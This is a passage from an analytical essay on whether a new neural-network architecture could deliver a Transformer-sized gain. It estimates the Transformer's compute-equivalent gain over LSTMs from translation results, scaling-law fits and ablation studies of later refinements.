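# Could another discovery like the Transformer make language models ten times more capable or faster?

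## The claim and the background needed to judge it

"Attention Is All You Need", a 2017 paper from Google, introduced the Transformer, a design for neural networks. ChatGPT, Claude and most other well-known chatbots run on its descendants. Before 2017 the leading design for language was the LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that works through a text one piece at a time. A model's architecture is the fixed plan of computation inside it, and people in the field treat the step from the LSTM to the Transformer as the standard example of a discovery in architecture. In early 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that he expected another such discovery.

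### What Altman said

Altman made the remark at Stanford University on 14 February 2026, at the opening of the student hackathon TreeHacks. More than 1,000 people attended, according to The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026). Someone had asked him which part of AI now resembled OpenAI in 2016, undervalued but capable of a sudden rise. On the research side, he answered, "I bet there is another new architecture to find", and he thought it would be "as big of a gain as transformers were over LSTMs". He added that "you finally have models that are smart enough to help" with the search. The fullest printed version of his answer is in Smith's *Sam Altman Predicts Next 'Transformer-Level' Architecture Breakthrough*, which its own site labels as AI-generated. Other transcriptions differ by a word or two, but the meaning is the same.

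The Stanford Daily's report omitted the remark but quoted two other lines, one about today's sophomores graduating into a world with AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all areas) and one about spending a billion dollars this year to make three billion the next. Both lines are in the recording that contains the bet, so the date and place are fairly certain.

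Altman predicted a discovery but did not announce one, as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus correctly noted in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*. Marcus also contrasted the remark with Altman's claim, fourteen months earlier, that OpenAI already knew how to build AGI. He took it as an admission that larger models alone will not lead to AGI, which goes further than what Altman said. In the same talk, Altman told students to expect AGI before they graduated, and he suggested the new architecture as a good thing to work on without saying that AGI depended on it. The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back* quotes him telling listeners at Stanford that betting against the scaling of language models "feels quite misguided". That opinion is compatible with his interest in a new architecture, because an architecture that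 gets more out of each training run is more valuable if larger runs keep producing better models.

He gave no figure for the gain, no date and no evidence. Ten is a round number that makes the bet checkable, and how close it is to the gain from the Transformer itself has to be measured. OpenAI has since spent some money on the search. In June 2026 it hired Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, from Google (The Information, 2026). His job is to lead research on architecture, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Hires Google AI Veteran Noam Shazeer After $2.7B Character.AI Deal*. A company might make that hire even if it had no promising new architecture.

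### Tokens, parameters, training and inference

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Tokens are usually short words or fragments of longer ones. Given "The tree lost its", a good model assigns a high probability to "leaves", a lower one to "bark" and one near zero to "seventeen".

A model's parameters hold what it has learned. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in Transformer, a news outlet that shares the architecture's name, describes parameters as numerical knobs that set the strength of the connections between a model's units. Large models have hundreds of billions of them.

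Training sets the model's parameters, which start at random values. The training program feeds in real text, compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable. Researchers track progress with the loss, which falls as predictions improve. It is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A model that gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 on that token, and a model that gives it one in twenty has a loss of 3.0.

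The cost of all this has a handy approximation for ordinary Transformers. Each parameter takes part in about six arithmetic operations per training token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction, so

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A training method ten times as efficient would achieve the same result with about 6 × 10²³.

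Inference is the use of the finished model, whose parameters no longer change. The model produces one token, the software appends it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text to produce the next token.

### How an LSTM and a Transformer process a sentence

The sentence "The tree lost its bark" has five words, which we can treat as five tokens. Both designs first turn each token into a vector, a list of numbers that represents it. They differ in how they connect "bark" with "tree", which is needed to tell that "bark" here means the covering of a tree and not the sound a dog makes.

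An LSTM carries a memory of fixed size from left to right. At each token it computes

new memory = f × old memory + i × new content,

where f and i are lists of numbers between 0 and 1, the "gates", which the network works out afresh from the current token and its own previous output. The gate f sets how much of the past survives and i how much of the present goes in. By the time "bark" arrives, the only trace of "tree" is whatever remains after the updates at "lost", "its" and "bark" itself. With f at 0.9 throughout, that is 0.9³, or about 73%. After a hundred further tokens it would be under 0.003%. A well-trained LSTM can hold f near 1 for things that matter, which is the point of having gates, but everything it keeps has to share the same fixed space.

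A Transformer connects the two words directly, by attention. In each layer, every token's vector yields three new ones: a query, a key and a value. To update "bark", the model multiplies the query of "bark" with the key of each token up to and including itself, which gives one score per token. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to one and takes the weighted average of the values:

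update for token i = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ, with wᵢⱼ proportional to exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d),

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. If "tree" gets a weight of 0.6, the new vector for "bark" moves a long way towards trees. It would make no difference to the number of steps if "tree" stood four thousand tokens back instead of three. A small network then processes each token's vector separately, and the next layer repeats the whole procedure, typically for dozens of layers. In models that generate text, a mask blocks all later tokens, so "tree" cannot draw on "bark". Without the mask the model could simply copy the answer that it is supposed to predict.

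This arrangement lets a Transformer train on all positions at once. The training text is complete from the start, and the five-word sentence already contains four exercises, such as predicting "tree" from "The" and "lost" from "The tree". An LSTM has to do them in order, since its memory after "its" depends on its memory after "lost". In a Transformer, the first-layer result for "its" depends on the starting vectors of the tokens up to and including "its", not on the first-layer results of earlier tokens. The chip can therefore compute the first layer for every position together, then the second layer. For a text of 1,000 tokens, one LSTM layer takes 1,000 successive steps. A Transformer with 50 layers goes through its layers in 50 steps, whether the text has 1,000 tokens or 10,000.

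Nearly all training runs on graphics chips (GPUs), which do thousands of multiplications at once and waste most of their capacity on a job that arrives one step at a time. In *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, Dubach attributes the Transformer's success to how well it suits this hardware, not to any theoretical superiority of attention. That may be too strong, since direct access to distant words surely helps too. But part of the Transformer's achievement was keeping the chips busy, which a count of operations doesn't measure.

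The advantage disappears when the model writes. A Transformer takes in the full prompt at once, as Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* explains, but it has to produce each word of its reply before starting the next.

### Why long texts are expensive

Attention compares tokens in pairs, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the text's length. Dubach draws the comparisons as a grid, in which four tokens make 4 × 4 = 16 comparisons and eight make 64. The mask removes nearly half of them, leaving n(n+1)/2 for n tokens, but doubling the length still roughly quadruples the number. A text of 1,000 tokens has about half a million pairs, and one of 2,000 has about two million.

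Verdict's *Could Sparse Attention become the future of generative AI?* gives the rule that doubling the input roughly quadruples the computation. That holds for attention, but the rest of each layer handles tokens one by one, so its computation only doubles. In the textbook design, if the model's internal vectors have length D and the text has n tokens, a layer uses about 4nD operations per token to compare and mix tokens and about 24D² for everything else. The two are equal when n = 6D, which is about 49,000 tokens for a large model with D = 8,192. At 4,096 tokens, comparing and mixing tokens takes only about 8% of that model's total computation.

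An architecture that removed the quadratic term would save little computation on a short question but a great deal on a thousand-page file, so any claim about speed or cost needs to specify a context length.

The Transformer also needs memory that grows in proportion to the text, because the software stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them at every step. Dubach gives roughly 320 GB for a model with 70 billion parameters and a context of one million tokens, or about 320 kilobytes per token. An LSTM's memory stays the same size however long the text gets. So although Altman uses the Transformer as his yardstick for a discovery, generating long text took more memory with it than before.

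A cleverer program probably can't compute attention in less than quadratic time. Dubach cites a proof by Duman Keles and colleagues that this is impossible unless a foundational conjecture in complexity theory is false. The proof doesn't rule out replacing attention with another operation, which is one reason researchers look for new architectures.

### What belongs to architecture and what does not

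A model's architecture, its training data, the training method, the software that runs it and the chips it runs on determine how good, cheap and fast it is. Companies usually change several of these between one model and the next, then announce a single number for the combined effect.

Software gains are the easiest to isolate. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches for better programs, made one kernel (a small program that carries out one operation on the chip) in Gemini's training 23% faster without changing the model's architecture. Dubach reports that this cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Together, the two figures imply that the kernel took up only about a twentieth of the training time. Headline speedups often apply to a similarly small part of the system.

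Training method is harder to separate from architecture, because it changes what a model can do. OpenAI's o3, an early "reasoning" model, scored 87.5% on the ARC-AGI puzzle test. Dubach attributes such results to reinforcement learning (training that rewards correct answers) and to more computation at inference, when the model works at length before it answers. Neither requires a new architecture. Sceptics also disagree about why models still do some things badly. According to the publication Transformer, some blame the structure of language models and others blame the way companies train them. Only the first group has a reason to expect much from a new architecture.

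Two recent announcements show how a model's abilities can be credited to the wrong cause. The Miami company Subquadratic said that it had broken the quadratic bottleneck with a form of sparse attention, which compares only selected pairs of tokens, and presented its model as a new class of language model. It later conceded that it had not trained the model from scratch. Verdict quotes a former OpenAI researcher who thought it "almost surely a sparse attention fine tune" of someone else's open model. An outside evaluation supported some of the company's numbers, including near-perfect retrieval from texts of six and twelve million tokens. These long-context results may well come from the new attention mechanism. But if the researcher is right, much of the model's general ability came from the older model's parameters, and so from that model's data and training.

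The company Pathway already has a result that looks like a tenfold gain. Its BDH-CQ model, which it describes as "post-transformer", solved almost 30% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, while a small OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna on its low setting, scored slightly higher at about eleven times the cost. Live Science reports that many other models score far better on the test. BDH-CQ is a very small research model, with 150 million parameters, while Luna is a commercial model that has to answer questions on any subject. The comparison also measures cost by what companies charge per token. Because the models differ in size, data, purpose and pricing as well as architecture, it is unclear how much of the elevenfold difference in cost comes from the architecture.

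A fair test compares the new model with a matched baseline, a Transformer trained on the same data with equal compute and equally careful tuning, so that the two differ only in the change under test. Researchers can then estimate the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the Transformer would need to match the new model. If the Transformer needs ten times as many operations to reach the same loss, the gain is ten.

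### Four claims inside one bet

Altman's word "gain" could refer to several things, and a new architecture might deliver some of them and not others.

| Claim | What would make it true |
|---|---|
| Training compute | The new architecture reaches the same loss as a matched Transformer with a tenth of the operations |
| Capability | With equal training compute, the new model's abilities exceed the Transformer's by as much as the Transformer's exceeded the LSTM's |
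| Inference speed | The new model produces text of equal quality ten times as fast on the same chips |
| Discovery | An architecture with at least one of these properties exists, and someone will find it |

The claim about training compute is the easiest to judge, because loss and operations can both be measured. But reducing operations doesn't necessarily save money. An architecture that needs a tenth of the operations but leaves the chips idle nine-tenths of the time costs just as much to train, and the LSTM's inefficient use of GPUs shows that this is a real risk.

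Capability has no natural unit, so it is unclear what it would mean for a model to be ten times better at law. A developer who saves training compute can use it for a larger run and get a more capable model, but how much more capable has to be measured separately. A new architecture might also make possible something that Transformers do badly at any scale, in which case a compute-equivalent gain would be hard to define.

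A model's speed can vary independently of its training cost and the quality of its answers. Dubach reports that Google's Gemini Diffusion, an experimental model that works on many tokens in parallel instead of writing from left to right, reached 1,479 tokens per second. That figure doesn't measure what the model cost to train or how good its answers are. A model can also give better answers but run more slowly, and Dubach argues that an architecture with twice the benchmark score and a third of the inference performance would not win in the market. Speed can mean either latency (how quickly one user gets an answer) or throughput (how much text the system produces for all its users together), and engineers can often improve one by making the other worse.

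The discovery claim assumes both that a better architecture exists and that someone will find it. Such an architecture might exist and stay hidden for decades. Altman's remark that models are now smart enough to help bears only on the chances of finding it. One architecture that held up against matched baselines at large scale would confirm his prediction, but no number of failed candidates could refute it, because he set no date.

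## How large the Transformer's own gain was

In his bet, Altman used the step from the LSTM to the Transformer as the yardstick. Published estimates of the gain from that step range from about sevenfold to several hundredfold. They differ mostly because researchers compared different things and assumed different training budgets.

### One number, or one for every budget

Compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which the old method's training compute would have to grow to match the new method. Davidson and colleagues introduced it in 2023 to measure improvements made after training, and other researchers then applied it to training itself.

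A single number can describe the gain only if the gain is the same at every amount of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) instead defines the gain as a function f(C), which can vary with the number of operations C. The new method needs C/f(C) operations to produce a model as good as the one the old method produces with C operations.

The shape of that function follows from the scaling laws of the two designs. When researchers train a family of models on budgets of different sizes, the loss usually lies close to

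L = E + A(C/C₀)^(−γ),

where C is the training compute and C₀ a reference budget. E is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because even a perfect reader can't know for certain which word a writer will choose next. A is the loss above the floor at the reference budget, and the scaling exponent γ sets how fast that part shrinks. With γ = 0.08, ten times the compute multiplies it by 10^(−0.08), or 0.83.

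A new architecture can improve on an old one by having a smaller constant A. If it lowers A by 17% and leaves γ at 0.08, it does as well as the old design would with ten times the compute, whether the budget is 10¹⁸ operations or 10²⁵. In general, the gain in compute is (A_old/A_new)^(1/γ). Since 1/γ is 12.5 here, small differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute. If the old design is poorly tuned and its loss above the floor is 5% higher than it needs to be, the apparent gain nearly doubles.

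Or the new architecture can have a better exponent, and then the gain grows with the budget. Take two designs that tie at 10¹⁶ operations, the older with γ = 0.08 and the newer with γ = 0.10. They reach the same loss when

(C_old/10¹⁶)^0.08 = (C_new/10¹⁶)^0.10,

which gives C_new/10¹⁶ = (C_old/10¹⁶)^0.8 and therefore

gain = C_old/C_new = (C_old/10¹⁶)^0.2.

When the older design uses 10²¹ operations, the gain is (10⁵)^0.2 = 10, so the newer one needs only 10²⁰. If the older design uses 10²⁶, the gain is 100 and the newer one needs 10²⁴. Below the tie at 10¹⁶ operations, the older design needs less computation. At 10¹¹ operations the formula gives a gain of one tenth, so an engineer who tried both designs only on tiny models would have kept the older one.

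Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, illustrates the same distinction by plotting capability against compute as a line. A better constant shifts the line left, while a better exponent changes its slope.

When a new design changes the slope, the size of its gain depends on the compute budget, so a reported gain means little without the budget and the design that budget refers to. In the example, the newer design does with 10²⁴ operations what the older design needs 10²⁶ to do. This hundredfold gain can be described as the gain at either budget, and people who write "at 10²⁴" don't always say which design's budget they mean.

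The formula also assumes that both designs level off at the same loss. If the older design levels off at a higher loss, no amount of compute would let it match the newer design once the newer one's loss falls below that level, and the gain then has no finite value.

### What the 2017 paper measured

The Transformer started out as a translation system. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, trained it on about 4.5 million pairs of English and German sentences and, separately, on 36 million English–French pairs. They scored the output with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. These are their results beside those of the main rivals, with training costs in operations:

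| System | German BLEU | German cost | French BLEU | French cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT (LSTM) | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 39.92 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| GNMT, ensemble | 26.30 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 41.16 | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| ConvS2S (convolutional) | 25.16 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 40.46 | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S, ensemble | 26.36 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 41.29 | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
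| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

GNMT, Google's translation system from the year before, was a recurrent network. It had eight LSTM layers to read the source sentence and eight to write the translation, according to *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019), a paper on a standard set of speed tests that includes GNMT. ConvS2S was a convolutional network, which processes words in small overlapping windows. An ensemble combines the predictions of several separately trained models. The training compute listed in the table suggests that each ensemble had about eight models.

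The fairest comparison for Altman's purposes is between a single GNMT model and a single Transformer. On German, the base Transformer scored 2.7 BLEU points higher than GNMT with a seventh of the training compute, and the big Transformer scored 3.8 points higher with the same compute. On French, the base model scored lower than GNMT, but the big model beat it with a sixth of the compute. ("Attention Is All You Need" gives the big model's French score as 41.8 in the abstract and the table but 41.0 in the text. Either figure beats the single GNMT, though 41.0 would put it just below the GNMT ensemble.) In the comparisons where the Transformer used a sixth or a seventh of the compute, it also translated better, so six and seven are lower limits on how many times less compute it needed to match GNMT.

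*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) compared how much computation the Transformer and GNMT needed to reach the same performance in English-to-French translation. The Transformer matched GNMT about 68% of the way through its training run, after some 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. GNMT had taken 1.4 × 10²⁰, about nine times as many.

A second comparison was with Seq2Seq, an LSTM translator from 2014. Seq2Seq took 4.0 × 10¹⁹ operations to train, and the base Transformer matched its translation quality after about 6.6 × 10¹⁷, a fifth of the way through training, for a gain of 61. The two comparisons use different quality targets, so dividing one gain by the other wouldn't give an exact measure of earlier progress, but much of the 61 probably reflects improvements in LSTM translators by 2016. GNMT already used attention to connect the half that read the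 source text with the half that wrote the translation, and the Transformer kept the attention but dropped the recurrent part.

Vaswani and colleagues estimated these "training costs" by multiplying the training time by the number of GPUs and by an estimate of the speed each type of GPU can sustain, not by counting operations. The base Transformer ran for twelve hours on eight chips, each rated at 9.5 trillion operations a second, which comes to 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter and token, a model with 65 million parameters trained on that amount of text needed only about 10¹⁸. The estimates therefore measure chip time, including time when the chips were idle. An LSTM leaves chips idle more than a Transformer does, so some of the sevenfold gain may come from busier hardware, which makes it a better measure of the chip time Google saved than of the arithmetic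 the architecture saved.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) used the same results to arrive at a much higher range, 20 to 50. The lower figure is 7.7 × 10¹⁹ divided by the base model's 3.3 × 10¹⁸, and the upper figure is 1.2 × 10²¹ divided by the big model's 2.3 × 10¹⁹. Both of the larger numbers are the training compute for the ConvS2S ensemble. (The paper describes the first as the compute for French, but it is for German.) The range therefore compares the Transformer with eight convolutional models combined. Using the compute for a single ConvS2S model instead gives about 3 and 6.5. Neither range measures the Transformer's gain over the LSTM.

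The smaller of these figures also shows that in 2017 the LSTM was no longer the most efficient design to train. On English-to-German translation, ConvS2S had already scored higher than GNMT, an LSTM model, with less than half the training compute. The Transformer's saving was therefore smaller against the best alternative of its day than against the LSTM.

The 2017 paper also includes a test of learning from little data. Models were trained to mark the grammatical structure of English sentences, using only about 40,000 examples. A four-layer Transformer scored 91.3 on a 100-point accuracy measure, while an earlier recurrent sequence-to-sequence network had scored 88.3 on the same data. Recurrent networks of that type had never reached the best results with so few examples. This sort of improvement is hard to express as a multiple of compute.

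### From translation to language models

Chatbots handle longer texts than the sentences used for translation. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) compared LSTMs and Transformers trained to predict the next token in web pages, with the same data and the same context length, 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of the context as well as the Transformers did, but fell behind on later tokens.

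This is what one would expect from a memory of fixed size. The Transformer's gain therefore depends on the length of the texts as well as the size of the budget, and a test on short passages would make the gain look small.

Kaplan and colleagues compared LSTMs and Transformers with equal numbers of parameters, not counting the table that turns tokens into vectors. They didn't plot the LSTMs' loss against training compute, so their experiment gives no compute-equivalent gain. It casts some doubt on the assumption that both architectures have the same loss floor, since adding parameters didn't let the LSTMs catch up with the Transformers on later tokens within the range tested.

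Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated the gain from published results for 103 Transformers and 127 other models, mostly recurrent networks such as LSTMs, on standard collections of Wikipedia articles and newspaper text. They fitted a single scaling law to all the results, with a term for the general improvement of methods from year to year and a separate factor for being a Transformer. That factor lowered the loss by 4.6%. To convert this into compute, they calculated how far they could shrink a Transformer and its training data before its predicted loss rose to that of the older designs. This gave a 7.2-fold gain, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7.

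Ho and colleagues' estimate of 7.2 applies to a budget of 10²⁵ operations, which they took as the frontier at the time. At 10²² they get 6.6. The gain barely changes because their formula assumes that the Transformer improves the constant but not the exponent, so the similarity of the two figures isn't evidence that the gain is nearly the same at every scale. They also tried formulas in which exponents differed or changed over time, and several fitted about as well, but the data are too noisy to show which is right. They didn't control for context length, and they note that tests on more than 1,000 tokens might favour the Transformer more.

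Converting the improvement in loss into compute adds more uncertainty. A 4.6% improvement is equivalent to 7.2 times the compute only if loss falls as a power of compute with an exponent of about 0.024. Kaplan and colleagues, who also fitted a power law with no minimum loss, found an exponent of 0.050 for Transformers. With that exponent, the same improvement would be equivalent to about 2.6 times the compute.

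Gundlach and colleagues write that the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues attributes a 60-fold gain to the step from LSTM to Transformer, but the study's estimate is 7.2-fold. The 60 most likely comes from the paragraph just before that estimate, where Ho and colleagues explain compute-equivalent gain and quote Hernandez and Brown's figure of 61 as an example. That figure is for one translation task and includes three years of progress since an early LSTM system. The 7.2 is an average over many language models and excludes the progress that all designs shared, which the study counts in a yearly trend.

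### The case for a gain that grows

Only Gundlach and colleagues have trained both designs at a series of sizes in order to compare their scaling exponents as language models. Most of the team works at MIT. They used one set of web text, one way of splitting it into tokens and one method for choosing the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. For every architecture they tried eight learning rates at each of eleven widths and fitted a curve through the best ones. The LSTM followed a well-regarded recipe from 2017. After subtracting a floor of 1.9, they fitted these exponents:

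| Design | Exponent γ |
|---|---|
| LSTM, one layer | 0.067 |
| Transformer with 2017-style components | 0.089 |
| Transformer with current components | 0.093 |

The later refinements hardly changed the slope, while the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer changed it by a third. With these exponents, the gain from that switch roughly doubles each time the Transformer's budget grows tenfold.

They report that the LSTM needed 7.9 times the compute of a current Transformer to reach a loss 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times to reach 2.5 above it. Models at these levels are very weak. Their total losses are 5.3 and 4.4, which means they typically give the correct token a probability of about one in 200 and one in 80, respectively.

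The larger figures come from extending the fitted curves, which give a gain of about 77-fold at 2017 compute budgets and 352-fold at the 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² operations. The paper doesn't state the 2017 budget alongside the gain, but its assumed budget growth of 4.1 times a year implies roughly 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, close to the amount used to train the base Transformer.

The factor of 352 compares the LSTM with a Transformer scaled by Kaplan and colleagues' rule, which was to use most of any extra compute for more parameters and relatively little for more text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that parameters and text should grow in proportion. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this correction contributed a further factor of 3.7 in 2023. Counting it separately makes sense in a history of progress, since it changed the training method, but less sense in a comparison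 of architectures, because their LSTM already has the better balance. If both designs get the best balance, the gain from architecture in 2023 becomes 352 × 3.7, or about 1,300.

According to Epoch AI, the first version of the paper reported a total gain of over 20,000 at 10²³ operations from the LSTM to a modern Transformer with all refinements. The current version reports a total gain of 3,360 at 1.3 × 10²² operations. Part of that drop is due to the smaller budget. At the bottom of the range, the figures rose slightly, from 6.3 and 26 to 7.9 and 29.

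### How far to trust the large figures

The Transformers in these experiments had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs had between 1.6 and 20.5 million. The largest LSTM, trained on 40 tokens per parameter, used about 10¹⁷ operations. According to the fitted curve, an LSTM would need about 8 × 10¹⁷ operations to reach 2.5 above the floor, so even the figure of 29 seems to depend on a short extrapolation. At 10¹⁷ operations, where the LSTM runs end, the two curves differ by a factor of about 14. The experiments support a range of 8 to 14 more or less directly.

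The 352-fold gain depends on a long extrapolation. The published exponents reproduce that figure only if 1.3 × 10²² operations is the Transformer's budget. The matching LSTM would then need 352 times as much, or 4.6 × 10²⁴ operations, so its curve would have to hold for nearly eight orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM trained for the study. If 1.3 × 10²² were the LSTM's budget, the same curves would give a gain of about 200. Epoch AI complained of "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude", but it was counting from the Transformer runs, which reached larger budgets than the LSTM runs.

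Small errors in the slope grow over such a distance. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction, holding the loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, their total for 2023 ranged from 485 to 35,860, compared with their original estimate of 3,360. They varied only the gap between LSTM and Transformer, so the factor of 352 must change in proportion, from about 50 to about 3,800. The statistical error of the fit is far smaller than 25%, but it measures only how well a line fits these particular points, not whether the line stays straight beyond them or whether another group's LSTM would have a different line.

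The choice of LSTM is the weaker spot, in my reading of the numbers that the team provides.

The recurrent model has a single layer, at most 384 units wide. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the table of token vectors uses about 19.3 million of the largest version's 20.5 million parameters, leaving little more than a million for the recurrent layer. The widest Transformer has sixteen layers, which hold more than half of its parameters. GNMT, the LSTM that the Transformer had to beat in 2017, also had sixteen layers, with connections that skip over layers to make deep networks easier to train.

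Gundlach and colleagues tested a two-layer LSTM. It was worse than the one-layer version at every size and improved more slowly, which agrees with earlier work on small LSTMs. But this may only mean that nobody has found out how to train a deeper one well on this kind of data. One of their checks suggests how much such choices matter. The 2017 recipe included dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to stop it from memorising. An LSTM of width 64 ended at a loss of 6.5 with dropout and 5.9 without it. On the fitted LSTM curve, getting the same improvement from compute alone would take roughly eight times as much. They removed the dropout, but another setting of similar importance could still be wrong. If better tuning took a further 10% off the LSTM's loss above the floor, the measured gain of 7.9 would fall below two.

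They concede that they found very little research on how to scale LSTMs, and that the field took years to learn how to scale Transformers. They also point out that researchers long thought stochastic gradient descent, a simple training algorithm, was unsuitable for Transformers, until a 2025 study found settings that made it work nearly as well as the alternatives.

Some of the biases favor the LSTM. The experiments used passages of 128 tokens, and Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs do about as well as Transformers early in the context. The Transformer's lead would probably have been larger with passages of several thousand tokens. But the LSTM's training signal reached back only 32 tokens at a time, which made it harder for the network to learn connections across even these short passages.

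Evidence from other studies on the exponents is mixed. Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that Transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs in modelling speech. Hestness and colleagues in 2017, and Bansal and colleagues in a 2022 study of translation, found that exponents changed little between architectures. The two earlier estimates that Gundlach and colleagues cite as close to their 77 give it little support. One is the misattributed 60, and the other is the range of 20 to 50 that Sanderson and colleagues took from convolutional ensembles.

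The figure of 77 is also hard to reconcile with the translation results, where the Transformer's measured gain over GNMT was seven to nine at about the same budgets. Short sentences and GNMT's use of attention may explain some of the difference. But GNMT was also a deep LSTM that Google's engineers had put a lot of effort into, so the discrepancy could also come from a weak LSTM baseline in the newer experiments. The Transformer's gain probably does grow with scale, given the speech results and the trouble LSTMs have with later tokens, but how fast it grows is much less certain.

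### A number for the bet

Arranged by how the researchers got them, the estimates look like this:

| Estimate | Older design | Transformer's budget | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaswani and colleagues, German | GNMT | 3 × 10¹⁸ | At least 7, in chip time |
| Hernandez and Brown, French | GNMT | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 9, in chip time |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | One-layer LSTM | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ | 8 to 14 |
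| Ho and colleagues, statistical | Mostly recurrent networks | 10²⁵ | 7.2 (3.3 to 45.7) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated to 2017 | One-layer LSTM | About 3 × 10¹⁸ | 77 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated to 2023 | One-layer LSTM | 1.3 × 10²² | 352 |

In experiments that trained both designs, LSTMs needed about ten times as much compute as Transformers to perform equally well. These experiments cover Transformer training runs of up to roughly 10¹⁹ operations. Tenfold is therefore a fair reading of "as big of a gain as transformers were over LSTMs" if the phrase refers to what anyone could have measured in 2017.

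At the budgets of current models, the Transformer's gain over the LSTM could be a hundredfold or more. Nobody has trained a large LSTM to find out, partly because an LSTM processes tokens one at a time, so a run of 10²⁴ operations would leave most of a modern data centre idle. Ho and colleagues point out that their figure of 7.2 may understate the Transformer's importance for this reason, since the design made it possible for developers to use so much compute. No successor can repeat that part of the gain over the Transformer, which already keeps the chips in use.

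A successor could still gain more from added compute than the Transformer does, just as the Transformer gained more than the LSTM. If its scaling exponent exceeded the Transformer's by the same ratio as the 2017-style Transformer's exceeded the LSTM's, and the two designs performed equally well at 10²⁰ operations, then at 10²⁵ operations the successor would match a Transformer using about 44 times as much compute.

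## What architecture has added since 2017

The Transformer has kept improving since 2017, so a successor has to beat the current version. How much a tenfold gain would matter depends on how fast that version improves without a breakthrough. A tenfold discovery would save two years if routine work delivers the same gain every two years, but a decade if routine work on architecture takes that long to match it. Published estimates support both answers, mainly because researchers count different things as "algorithmic progress".

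### Small changes to the Transformer

Gundlach and colleagues tested the best-known refinements one at a time on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. In each ablation, they swapped one component for an alternative, tried a few learning rates, and measured how much compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Change | What it affects | Gain in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising before each layer instead of after it | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range | 1.87 |
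| AdamW instead of stochastic gradient descent | The training algorithm | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | How the model represents word order | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | The small network that processes each token | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm | A simpler formula for normalising | 1.09 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | How the step size changes during training | Under 1.05 |

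The training algorithm hardly counts as progress since 2017, because the original Transformer already used Adam, which performed about as well as AdamW in these tests. Multiplying the other gains together gives about 3.55, but when the team put all the old components back at once, the old-style Transformer needed only 1.33 times as much compute as the modern one.

The likely reason is that the components were developed to work together. An old part does worse in a model whose other parts are new than in its original one, so testing each part separately exaggerates what the new part contributed. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. They report the same shortfall for the whole path from the LSTM to the modern Transformer, where the separate gains multiply to 21.7 but the measured gain is 7.9. This isn't independent evidence, because the step from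 the LSTM to the old-style Transformer contributes a factor of about six to both figures, and almost all of the shortfall comes from the later refinements.

The figure of 1.33 is itself loose. It comes from curves fitted through many models, and a comparison of individual training runs gives 2.7.

The refinements also left the scaling exponent almost unchanged. Even if the small difference is real and holds at every scale, a gain of 1.33 at 10¹⁵ operations would grow to only about 3.7 at 10²⁵. The tests may still underestimate the benefit of some changes. They used passages of 128 tokens, and the benefit of a position encoding probably depends on the length of the text. Some normalisation methods also make large training runs less likely to fail, which a test on a tiny model can't show.

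### Mixture of experts

These experiments do not include the largest change to the Transformer since 2017, the mixture of experts. In an ordinary, or dense, Transformer, every token passes through the same small network in each layer. A mixture of experts replaces that network with many parallel ones, called experts, and adds a router that sends each token to only a few of them. The model can then have many more parameters with the same computation per token.

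Mixtures of experts are hard to train well at very small sizes, so Gundlach and colleagues took a figure from earlier studies instead. They credit the design with at most a twofold gain, the same at every budget. Newer work suggests the gain is larger.

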